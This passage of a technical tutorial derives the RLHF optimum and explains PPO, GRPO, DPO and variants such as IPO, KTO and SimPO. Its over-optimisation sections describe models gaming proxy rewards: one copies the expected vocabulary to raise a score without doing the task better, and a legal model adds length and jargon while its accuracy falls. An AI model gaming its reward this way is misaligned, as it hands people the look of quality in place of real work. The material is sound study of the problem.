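The Borda count is also often a reasonable compromise. Halpern and colleagues say it favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, though critics object that it rewards blandness. In the earlier example, the plain answer is somewhat useful to everyone, while the technical answer is useless to 40% of people. Average utility favours the technical answer only if we accept that a large benefit to some people outweighs its uselessness to others, and we cannot infer the size of that benefit from comparisons.

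Some hidden context can be given to the reward model as an input. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on dialogues that labellers had judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness. In the original data, the prompt indicated which criterion applied, and the models scored answers accordingly. To study the conflict between the two criteria, the researchers had to relabel half the data with GPT-3.5 so that the prompt no longer revealed the criterion. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on the mixed labels.

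Their own remedy stays close to a single reward. The model predicts a distribution of utilities for each response, which is wide where the labels conflict, and ranks responses by a low percentile of that distribution. In the better of two versions, this reduced the rate of harmful choices to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method does not require a record of which criterion each labeller used. It scores each response separately, so it needs no opponent in training.

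## Reinforcement learning against a learned reward

The second stage of RLHF trains the policy against the reward model. If the goal were only to maximise expected reward, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring response to each prompt, because any probability on another response would lower the average. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly, and in practice it makes text less fluent and less varied.

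RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β D_KL(π‖π_ref)

The expectation E is over responses y that the policy π generates for the prompt x, and training averages J over prompts. Another reason for the penalty, given by Liu and colleagues, is that a policy far from the reference may exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

### The optimal policy

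We can find the policy that maximises J by rewriting it as a single KL divergence plus a constant.

1. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so both terms fit into one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) [r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )]

2. Since r = β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)] )

3. The terms in the last square brackets don't sum to 1 over all responses. Call their sum Z(x) and divide by it to get a probability distribution:

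π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

4. Replacing the brackets in step 2 with Z(x) π*(y|x) gives

J(π) = −β D_KL(π‖π*) + β log Z(x)

The second term is the same for every policy. The first is never positive and is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and its penalised score is β log Z(x).

In the running example, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, multiplying each probability by exp(r) gives 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48, which sum to Z = 2.79. Dividing by Z gives a policy with probabilities 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. Its penalised score is log 2.79 ≈ 1.03, compared with 0.70 for the reference policy and 0.93 for the uniform one.

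| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | D_KL(π*‖π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

At β = 0.1, the policy gives B about 7 times in 100,000 and A about 5 times in a billion. The optimal policy under a weak penalty is therefore nearly the same as the collapsed policy that the penalty was meant to prevent.

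Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt x multiplies Z(x) by a constant factor but leaves π* unchanged. The optimal policy therefore does not depend on the per-prompt constants that comparisons cannot identify.

### Perturbed utility and Bayes' rule

Perturbed utility is economists' alternative to random utility for explaining why choices vary. In this account, a person picks a probability distribution π to maximise expected reward minus β c(π), where c is a convex cost. Zeng and colleagues mention that the cost may represent a limited capacity to process information or an aversion to ambiguity. If the cost is the KL divergence from a default policy, the solution is π*. With a uniform default and β = 1, the choice shares for A, B and C are 9.0%, 24.5% and 66.5%, exactly as with Gumbel noise, so we cannot tell from the shares alone which account is right. RLHF uses random utility for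 the labellers and perturbed utility for the policy.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the same formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In the example, the evidence raises the probability of C from 0.2 to 0.53. Training approximates this posterior by minimising D_KL(π‖π*), a method statisticians call variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that it was already known in research on control as inference.

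This interpretation separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. For example, if a chatbot must never swear, the target can be the reference policy restricted to responses without swear words. One can sample from this target without any training by drawing responses from the reference policy and discarding those that contain swear words.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that RLHF works because it minimises a divergence rather than because it maximises a reward. Reinforcement learning degenerates without the KL penalty, while Generative Distributional Control, which isn't reinforcement learning and minimises a divergence in the opposite direction, D_KL(π*‖π), gets comparable results. This is a good argument about the objective, but exp(r/β) is "evidence" only by analogy, since nobody observes it and developers can choose β freely. Korbak and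 colleagues acknowledge that their view gives limited guidance on settings such as β.

### Why Z(x) cannot be computed

Z(x) sums over all possible responses, which are too many to enumerate. We can compute the ratio π*(y|x)/π*(y'|x) for two given responses, because Z(x) cancels, but not the probability of either. We also cannot sample from π* token by token, because the probability of the first token depends on the rewards of all its continuations.

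Z(x) is also the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy, so it can be estimated from a sample, but the estimate can be poor when a few rare responses dominate the average. Suppose the reference policy also gives a response D one time in a million, and D has reward 4. At β = 1, D hardly affects Z. At β = 0.1, D makes Z about 2,400 times larger, and the optimal policy gives D 99.96% of the time. A sample of 1,000 responses from the reference policy would almost certainly miss D.

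### REINFORCE and the problem of noise

The usual algorithms avoid Z(x) by improving the policy step by step with samples of its own responses. The gradient of J is the average, over responses from π, of

[r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )] ∇log π(y|x)

This is the policy gradient from the section on SFT, with the KL penalty subtracted from the reward. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm, samples responses, computes this expression for each, and updates the parameters in the direction of the average.

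The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. In the running example, the true derivative with respect to the logit of C is 0.26 at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference and the penalty is zero. The first three columns of numbers show the estimate from a single sampled response, and the last shows how many responses are needed to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the true value.

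| Rewards used for A, B, C | If A | If B | If C | Standard deviation | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0 | −0.20 | 1.60 | 0.68 | 680 |
| 10, 11, 12 | −2.00 | −2.20 | 9.60 | 4.67 | 32,000 |
| −0.7, 0.3, 1.3 | 0.14 | −0.06 | 1.04 | 0.40 | 240 |

The three sets of rewards differ only by a constant, so they have the same optimal policy and the same true gradient. But REINFORCE needs over a hundred times as many responses with the second set as with the third, which is the original rewards minus their average of 0.7. A number subtracted in this way is called a baseline. A baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the average of ∇log π over the policy's own responses is zero. Later algorithms differ largely in how they obtain a baseline.

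### PPO

Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) was the standard algorithm in early RLHF, including InstructGPT. It gets its baseline from another network, the value model or critic, which predicts the reward to come from the text so far. The advantage Âₕ of token h is roughly the reward obtained after that token minus the reward the value model had predicted. Each token therefore has its own advantage, whereas REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of the whole response by one number.

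PPO also limits how far the policy moves in each round. Let ρₕ be the probability of token h under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

min[ ρₕ Âₕ , clip(ρₕ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₕ ]

where clip moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, a token with advantage 1 contributes more as its ratio rises to 1.2, and nothing extra beyond that. For a token with advantage −1, there is nothing to gain from lowering the ratio below 0.8. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If the ratio of a good token has fallen to 0.5, the unclipped value of 0.5 is the smaller one, so the gradient still pushes the token back up.

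Clipping limits how much the policy changes in each round of PPO. Many small changes can still add up to a large one, so PPO also needs the KL penalty to limit the policy's total distance from the reference policy.

PPO requires memory for the policy, reference policy, reward model and value model, and it needs fresh responses each round. Zeng and colleagues report an argument that gradients in language-model training are not noisy enough to justify PPO's safeguards. This argument has revived interest in simpler algorithms.

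### RLOO and GRPO

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples a group of G responses to the same prompt. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the others, so no value model is necessary. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group, divides by the group's standard deviation, and keeps PPO's clipping:

RLOO: Âⱼ = rⱼ − (average of the other G − 1 rewards)

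GRPO: Âⱼ = (rⱼ − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose that the policy gives A twice, B once and C once.

| Response | Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| A | 0 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| B | 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| C | 2 | 1.67 | 1.51 |

For C, RLOO gives an advantage of 2 − (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1.67, and GRPO gives (2 − 0.75)/0.83 = 1.51. Both algorithms apply the advantage to every token of the response, so unlike PPO, they don't assign separate credit to each token. Both also cancel any constant that the reward model adds to all responses to a prompt.

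RLOO's estimate is unbiased because the baseline for a response doesn't depend on that response. GRPO's average includes the response itself, but this only shrinks the advantages by a quarter in a group of four. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. If the rewards were 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, RLOO's advantages would be a hundred times smaller than before, and GRPO's would be unchanged. This scaling helps when a reward model barely distinguishes among the policy's responses, the problem that Razin and colleagues identified, but it also magnifies meaningless differences. Because GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt but not the KL penalty, the effective β varies between prompts, and π* with a single β no longer describes the target exactly.

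GRPO removes the value model but still needs a reward for every response. Zeng and colleagues describe it as not requiring a reward model, although the algorithm they present takes one as an input.

### Rewards from automatic checkers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic checker replaces the reward model. It can compare a final answer with a known solution or run code on test cases. The algorithms stay the same, with the checker's output used as r(x,y). DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 this way, using GRPO.

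Zeng and colleagues describe the rewards in a reproduction of that work. A response gets 1 for the right format and −1 for the wrong one. It also gets 2 for a correct answer, −1.5 for one that partly mismatches the solution, or −2 for a missing or unreadable one. A well-formatted response therefore totals 3 if its answer is correct and −0.5 if it partly mismatches. When one response in a group of four gets 3 and the others −0.5, GRPO's advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages, because GRPO normalises rewards within each group. If all four responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. The method therefore needs problems that the model sometimes solves.

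The formula for π* also applies when a correct answer earns 1 and any other earns 0. If the reference policy solves a problem 20% of the time, the optimal policy solves it 40% of the time at β = 1 and 99.98% at β = 0.1. The correct solutions all have the same reward, so they keep the same probabilities relative to each other as under the reference policy.

A checker doesn't make the estimation errors described in the section on reward models, but it covers only what its designers chose to check. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained purely on rule-based rewards, wrote poorly and mixed languages in its answers. To fix this in the final model, DeepSeek added SFT and preference-based training in later stages.

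### Preference collapse

Even when the reward model predicts people's choices perfectly, the optimal policy generally doesn't match their proportions. Suppose 60% of people prefer one drink recommendation and 40% another, and the reference policy gives both with equal probability. Under Bradley–Terry, the rewards differ by log 1.5. The log-odds under the optimal policy are this difference divided by β, so the odds are 1.5 at β = 1 but 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 at β = 0.1, which turns a 60/40 preference into a split of about 98/2.

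The reference policy is a second source of distortion. If it favours the less popular recommendation 9 to 1, then at β = 1 the odds for the popular one are 1.5 to 9, so it appears only 14% of the time. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this bias, in which minority preferences practically disappear. When they sampled pairs of responses from Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is responsible. If the average token has probability 0.5, a response ten tokens longer than another is about a thousand times less likely.

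Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with −log π:

maximise E[r(x,y) − log π(y|x)]

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so this objective rewards varied responses. The optimal policy follows Luce's choice formula, so it matches the preference shares that the reward implies. Xiao and colleagues derive the −log π term by solving a differential equation, and prove that the only other regularisers that produce this match are −log π plus terms that don't affect the optimum.

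The method produced bad text when applied directly. OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so lower usually means more natural text. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the number of possible responses may be the cause. Almost all of them are gibberish, and without a reference policy, gibberish responses can together have more probability than good ones, even if each has a low reward. Their practical version therefore uses −log π only for responses whose reference probability exceeds a threshold, and the usual KL term for the rest.

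With Llama 2 7B at β = 1, the best of three thresholds reduced the average KL divergence between the policy's and the reward model's preferences over pairs from 2.23 to 1.57. But the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the new term is meant to increase variety.

Another problem is that people's preferences are mostly about content, while the formula assigns probabilities to exact wordings. If a recommendation for coffee can be phrased in ten equally good ways and one for tea in only two, the formula makes a coffee recommendation five times as likely as a tea one, even if people like both drinks equally. This is the problem of near-copies from the section on discrete choice. Xiao and colleagues want the shares to match only where no single answer is correct. On a factual question, a policy that gives the wrong answer 40% of the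 time because 40% of labellers preferred it would be no improvement.

### Over-optimisation in a synthetic experiment

Now suppose the reward of 4 for the rare response D is an error, and D is actually a terrible answer. The optimal policy gives D only about twice in 100,000 responses at β = 1, but almost every time at β = 0.1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example in which the worst of three responses has the highest learned reward. That response makes up only 2% of the output before training, so the learned reward still correlates positively with quality, and a test on ordinary responses could easily miss the error.

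Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how such errors add up. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised policies against the proxies by reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling. Since the gold model could score any response, they could track the "true" reward throughout.

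The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, their fitted curve for the gain in gold reward is

R(d) = d(a − b log d), with d = √D_KL(π‖π_ref)

where a and b depend on the proxy model and its data. With a = 1 and b = 0.4 (invented values), the gain is 1 at a KL divergence of 1, peaks at 1.79 at a divergence of 20, and is down to 0.79 at 100.

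Bai and colleagues found that expected reward grows roughly in proportion to √KL during RLHF, which Korbak and colleagues say their Bayesian account doesn't yet explain. The formula for π* partly explains it. If rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy's expected reward exceeds the reference policy's by exactly σ√(2 D_KL(π*‖π_ref)). In the running example, σ is 0.78, which predicts a gain of 0.63 at β = 1, and the actual gain is 0.65. But the formula applies to optimal policies, and a policy in the middle of training needn't be optimal for any value of β.

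The coefficients a and b varied smoothly with the size of the proxy model. Larger policies gained less from the optimisation, but the gap between proxy and gold reward was similar, and the peak came at about the same KL divergence. The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward, so stopping an unpenalised run at the same divergence would have worked about as well.

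### What later work adds

The gold model in this experiment was itself a reward model, so the learned reward's errors relative to human judgements may follow different patterns. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring responses. We can check this with the formula for π*. Suppose that true rewards under the reference policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1. We compare a correct reward model with one that reverses the order of the best 10% of responses and one that reverses the order of the worst 10%. The entries are the expected true rewards.

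| β | Correct model | Best 10% reversed | Worst 10% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

If the reward model's errors are at the top of the reward range, the true reward rises and then falls as the KL penalty weakens, while errors at the bottom have no visible effect. The reward model could have the same overall accuracy in both cases.

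An imperfect reward need not lead to over-optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of methods that select among responses without training, in which the true reward may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. The 2026 article also shows that over-optimisation can occur without training the model's weights. In one case, changing a prompt raised a score for how well the model's reasons matched the expected ones from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the model copied the expected vocabulary. Its precision at the actual task, finding defects, did not improve.

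It is less clear how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the dataset but, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), did not find an explicit law for its effect. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), finds that over-optimisation persists across RLHF, DPO and selection among responses.

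A recent example comes from legal reasoning. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model with GRPO and tested it on 320 held-out questions. Its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. Meanwhile, its answers became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. The decline began early, as measurements on a smaller set of 84 questions show:

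| Training step (of 476) | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

With 84 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 5 points. The KL values are much smaller than those in the curve above, but they may be per-token averages, in which case 0.0073 would be about 2 over a 300-token response. Even at these values, accuracy fell from the first checkpoint to the last, with no sign of the initial improvement that Gao and colleagues found. A KL limit that was safe with one reward may therefore be far too loose with another, and this cannot be seen from the proxy reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

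## Direct preference optimisation: the derivation and the loss

The formula for π* gives the optimal policy for a known reward. Every policy is optimal for some reward, so DPO inverts the formula to write the reward in terms of the policy, then fits the policy directly to the comparisons.

### The derivation

We start from the optimum of RLHF's penalised objective, π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

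1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

2. The term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt but not on the response. It is therefore the same number for the winner y_w and the loser y_l, and cancels when we subtract:

r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β log( π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) )

3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, y_w beats y_l with probability σ of this difference. The win probability now depends only on the two policies.

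4. We don't know π*, so we put the policy π that we are training in its place. Writing r̂(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for its implicit reward, the negative log-probability of the label is

ℓ_DPO = −log σ( r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l) )

This is the loss used to train a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's output. The sum over all possible responses cancels, so the loss depends only on the probabilities of the two responses in the comparison.

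The cancellation in step 2 requires both responses to answer the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts, which Sun and colleagues found useful for reward models, would leave two different values of Z in the formula. Rafailov and colleagues extend DPO to rankings of any length by making the same substitution in the Plackett–Luce model, where Z(x) again cancels from every fraction.

In the running example, with β = 1, the numbers are:

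| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Optimal policy π* | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Ratio of the two | 0.358 | 0.973 | 2.645 |
| Implicit reward (log of the ratio) | −1.027 | −0.027 | 0.973 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each implicit reward is the true reward minus the constant log Z = 1.027, so the differences between implicit rewards equal the differences between true rewards. If labellers compare the three pairs equally often, the average DPO loss is 0.693 for the reference policy and 0.510 for π*, the minimum over all policies. The loss grows without limit as a policy approaches always giving C, because labellers sometimes prefer A or B to C.

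### The gradient

The gradient of the loss for one comparison is

∇ℓ_DPO = −β σ( r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w) ) [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ]

Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so the term ∇log π(y_w|x) raises the probability of the winner, as SFT would if the winner were a demonstration. The term −∇log π(y_l|x) lowers the probability of the loser, which is SFT with the sign reversed.

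The factor σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) scales both the gradient term that raises the likelihood of y_w and the one that lowers the likelihood of y_l. As in the gradient for a reward model, it is the predicted probability of the opposite label, so pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. The reference policy is fixed, so it influences training only through this factor.

"Wrong order" refers to the implicit rewards, which measure how far the policy has moved from the reference, and not to the probabilities. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. This includes the pair C and A, even though the policy gives A more than twice as often as C.

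### One update

Suppose the policy starts at the reference, has a separate logit for each response, and learns from one comparison in which C beat B. The step size is 1.

1. Both implicit rewards are 0, so the weight is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

2. The difference ∇log π(C) − ∇log π(B) is 1 for the logit of C, −1 for the logit of B and 0 for the logit of A.

3. The logit of C therefore rises by 0.5 and the logit of B falls by 0.5.

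4. The new probabilities of A, B and C are 0.494, 0.180 and 0.326.

5. The implicit rewards are now −0.012, −0.512 and 0.488. C leads B by exactly 1, and the loss is 0.31.

A second step on the same comparison would have a weight of only 0.27. With this one label, the lead would keep growing, but more and more slowly. With 73 labels for C and 27 for B, the opposing gradients cancel when the lead is 1, as they did for the reward model.

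The balance depends on the weight. If every comparison had the same weight, the net push towards C would be proportional to 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 however far the policy had already moved, and B's probability would fall towards zero. Rafailov and colleagues tried an unweighted objective, which raises the log-probability of winners and lowers that of losers. When trained with it to summarise Reddit posts, a model produced meaningless text, including long runs of the word "when".

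β determines how far the policy has to move to fit a given preference. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default, and 0.5 for summaries. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 requires the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's to grow by a factor of e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. If the winner has 200 tokens and the loser's probability stays the same, raising the probability of each of the winner's tokens by about 5% is enough.

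### The equivalence theorem

Rafailov and colleagues prove that replacing rewards with policies loses no generality. If β > 0 and π_ref gives every response a positive probability, as a softmax does, then for every reward r there is exactly one policy whose implicit reward equals r up to a constant for each prompt.

The derivation showed that π* is such a policy. It is the only one, because if the implicit rewards of two policies π and π' differ by f(x), then π'(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β) for every response y. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so exp(f(x)/β) must be 1 and the two policies are the same. As earlier sections showed, the constants don't matter. Among all the rewards that differ from 0, 1 and 2 by a constant, the implicit reward is the one for which Z(x) = 1.

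It follows that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy, π* for the true reward, under four conditions:

1. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward r.

2. The policies that training can reach include π* for that reward.

3. The comparisons cover all responses, with enough labels for the observed shares to match the true win probabilities.

4. Training finds the minimum of the loss.

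With Bradley–Terry labels and full coverage, the average loss on each pair is smallest when the difference in implicit rewards equals the difference in true rewards. By the theorem, only π* has this property for all pairs. Coverage matters because the loss for a pair depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for the two responses. If labellers compared only B and C, the policies (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) and (0.900, 0.036, 0.064) would have the same loss.

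The labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model for the methods to recover the true reward, but not for them to agree. If the labels follow some other pattern, DPO and an equally flexible reward model still fit the same wrong reward to the same data (provided a finite best fit exists), and so lead to the same policy.

The condition that training finds the minimum matters because the DPO loss contains no KL penalty. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution, not during training. RLHF, by contrast, measures the policy's distance from the reference throughout training. The theorem compares only the policies that the two methods reach if optimisation succeeds, so it does not cover runs that stop early.

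*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proposes a further condition, that the RLHF optimum must make the preferred response more likely than the other. The derivation above doesn't need this condition if labels occur in Bradley–Terry proportions. In the earlier example of two drink recommendations, 60% of people prefer one drink, but RLHF's optimum at β = 1 recommends it only 14% of the time. That policy's implicit rewards differ by log 1.5, which gives a predicted win probability of exactly 60%, so the same policy minimises the DPO loss. The condition matters when each pair has a single label that the loss treats as certain.

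### Changing one part of the loss

Many later methods keep the general form of DPO but change part of it. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) introduces identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logistic function. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which does not need preference pairs. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) removes the reference policy and divides the log-probability of each response by the response's length.

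In the table, u = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for a single response, h = u_w − u_l is the winner's value of u minus the loser's, and a is a response's average log-probability per token. The text below explains z₀, and the remaining symbols are settings.

| Method | Loss | Data | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βh) | pairs | – |
| IPO | (h − 1/(2τ))² | pairs | keeps the policy near the reference even when labels are unanimous |
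| KTO | good response: λ_D [1 − σ(β(u − z₀))]; bad response: λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − u))] | single responses marked good or bad | such labels are cheaper and more plentiful |
| SimPO | −log σ(βa_w − βa_l − γ) | pairs | saves memory, and trains the quantity that guides generation |

### IPO: a bounded target

Azar and colleagues object to replacing preferences between pairs with a reward for each response, a step that DPO shares with RLHF. Their objective uses the preference probabilities directly, maximising the policy's expected win rate against responses from a fixed policy μ, minus a penalty of τ D_KL(π‖π_ref). *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as RLHF with the expected win rate as the reward. The formula for π* therefore still applies, with the win rate in place of r and τ in place of β.

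The squared loss in the table leads to that policy. Suppose a share p of labellers prefers the first of two responses. The loss pulls h towards 1/(2τ) for each of them and towards −1/(2τ) for everyone else, and the average loss is smallest at

h = (p − 1/2)/τ

If every labeller prefers the first response, IPO's target for h is 1/(2τ), whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as h goes to infinity. If h overshoots the target, IPO's gradient changes sign, so training lowers it again.

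If μ gives all responses equally often, the win rate is the Borda count from the section on preferences that no single reward can represent. In the running example, it is 0.30 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.70 for C. At τ = 1, IPO's optimal policy is (0.43, 0.31, 0.26), much closer to the reference than DPO's at β = 1, because the win rates are only 0.20 apart while the rewards are 1 apart. Setting τ to 0.20 would give nearly the same policy as DPO, but only because the win rates are evenly spaced. In general, no value of τ makes the two policies agree.

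A response's win rate also depends on the responses it is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives IPO's optimum as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference policy and μ, so changing the source of comparisons can change the optimum even if people's preferences stay the same.

Azar and colleagues place both methods in one family, called ΨPO, whose members apply some increasing function Ψ to the preference probability before averaging. IPO leaves the probability p unchanged. RLHF and DPO correspond to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which under Bradley–Terry is the difference in rewards. (Raheja and Pochhi use the name ΨPO for something else, a family of losses that apply Ψ to the margin βh.)

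### KTO: one response at a time

People often give feedback on a single response, for example by clicking a thumbs-up button. DPO can't use this feedback because its loss compares a preferred response with a rejected one. KTO instead compares the response with a reference point z₀, the average of u over the policy's own responses, which is by definition D_KL(π‖π_ref).

Computing z₀ exactly would require fresh responses, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the response to another prompt. They average u over these mismatched pairs and replace a negative average with zero. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased, but leaving out the reference point lowered the accuracy of a model based on Mistral 7B from 53.5% to 49.5% on a test of school mathematics.

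KTO is named after Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory proposes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and feel losses more strongly. KTO follows the theory only loosely. Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the theory's value function with the logistic function, because the original is numerically unstable in training. The settings λ_D and λ_U allow losses to count for more than gains, but both are 1 by default. For unbalanced data, the recommended values give good responses between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion.

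KTO also treats difficult examples differently from DPO. Its gradient weight on a good response is proportional to σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), where z = β(u − z₀). This factor is 0.25 at z = 0 and about 0.05 at both z = 3 and z = −3. DPO gives the largest weight to pairs that the model gets badly wrong, whereas KTO gives such examples almost no weight. This helps if the examples are mislabelled but hurts if they are correct and hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues mention both possibilities and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data if the model underfits.

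They also criticise DPO because its optimal policy can favour a response that only a minority prefers, as with the drink recommendations above. They prove that a KTO update with equal λ's always raises the relative likelihood of the majority's choice. But RLHF's optimum for the same β also favours the minority's choice in this example, so the criticism applies to the KL penalty rather than to DPO in particular.

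### SimPO: no reference policy

If the reference policy gave all responses equal probability, it would cancel from h, and DPO would depend only on the policy's own log-probabilities. SimPO starts from this simpler form and makes two additions.

The first is to divide each log-probability by the number of tokens. Longer responses tend to have much lower probabilities, so without the division, a winner that is longer than the loser would need inflated probabilities to score higher. Meng and colleagues found that leaving out the division led to longer but worse responses.

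The other addition is a margin γ. The weight falls below one half only when the winner's score exceeds the loser's by more than γ. The recommended ranges are 2 to 2.5 for β and 0.5 to 1.5 for γ. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the winner's average log-probability must exceed the loser's by 0.5, so the geometric mean of its token probabilities must be about 1.65 times the loser's.

Meng and colleagues argue that average log-probability roughly guides a model's text generation, while DPO trains the ratio of the model's probability to that of a reference model. After DPO training, the winner had a higher average log-probability than the loser in only about half of the training pairs. DPO can still have met its own objective, which concerns changes relative to the reference. If the reference strongly favours a loser, π* may favour it too.

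SimPO's loss is not derived from a KL-penalised objective, so the theorem establishing equivalence with RLHF doesn't apply, and nothing in the loss keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to keep it close, and report that the KL divergence stayed low in practice.

### What DPO saves

DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy, two of the four networks that PPO keeps in memory. It uses the reference policy only to compute the log-probabilities of responses already in the dataset, so developers can do this once and then unload the reference policy.

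DPO usually saves more time by generating no text during training. A model has to write a new response one token after another, but it can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing response at once. Because DPO samples no responses, it also avoids the sampling noise of REINFORCE and its successors, so it needs no baseline. Training still has noise from using small batches of comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues print code for the loss, which takes only a few lines.

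These savings depend on having suitable comparisons. In the standard recipe, developers sample both responses from the reference policy, π_ref, and ask people which they prefer. Public datasets often contain responses from another model. If that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the starting model on the winning responses and use the result as π_ref, so that it is closer to the model that produced the data.

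DPO also cannot learn from prompts without labelled responses. A reward model can score new responses to any prompt, which is how InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used prompts without human labels. To use such prompts with DPO, developers would have to generate pairs of responses and label them, which is part of the work that DPO otherwise avoids.

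## When direct preference optimisation and RLHF give different answers

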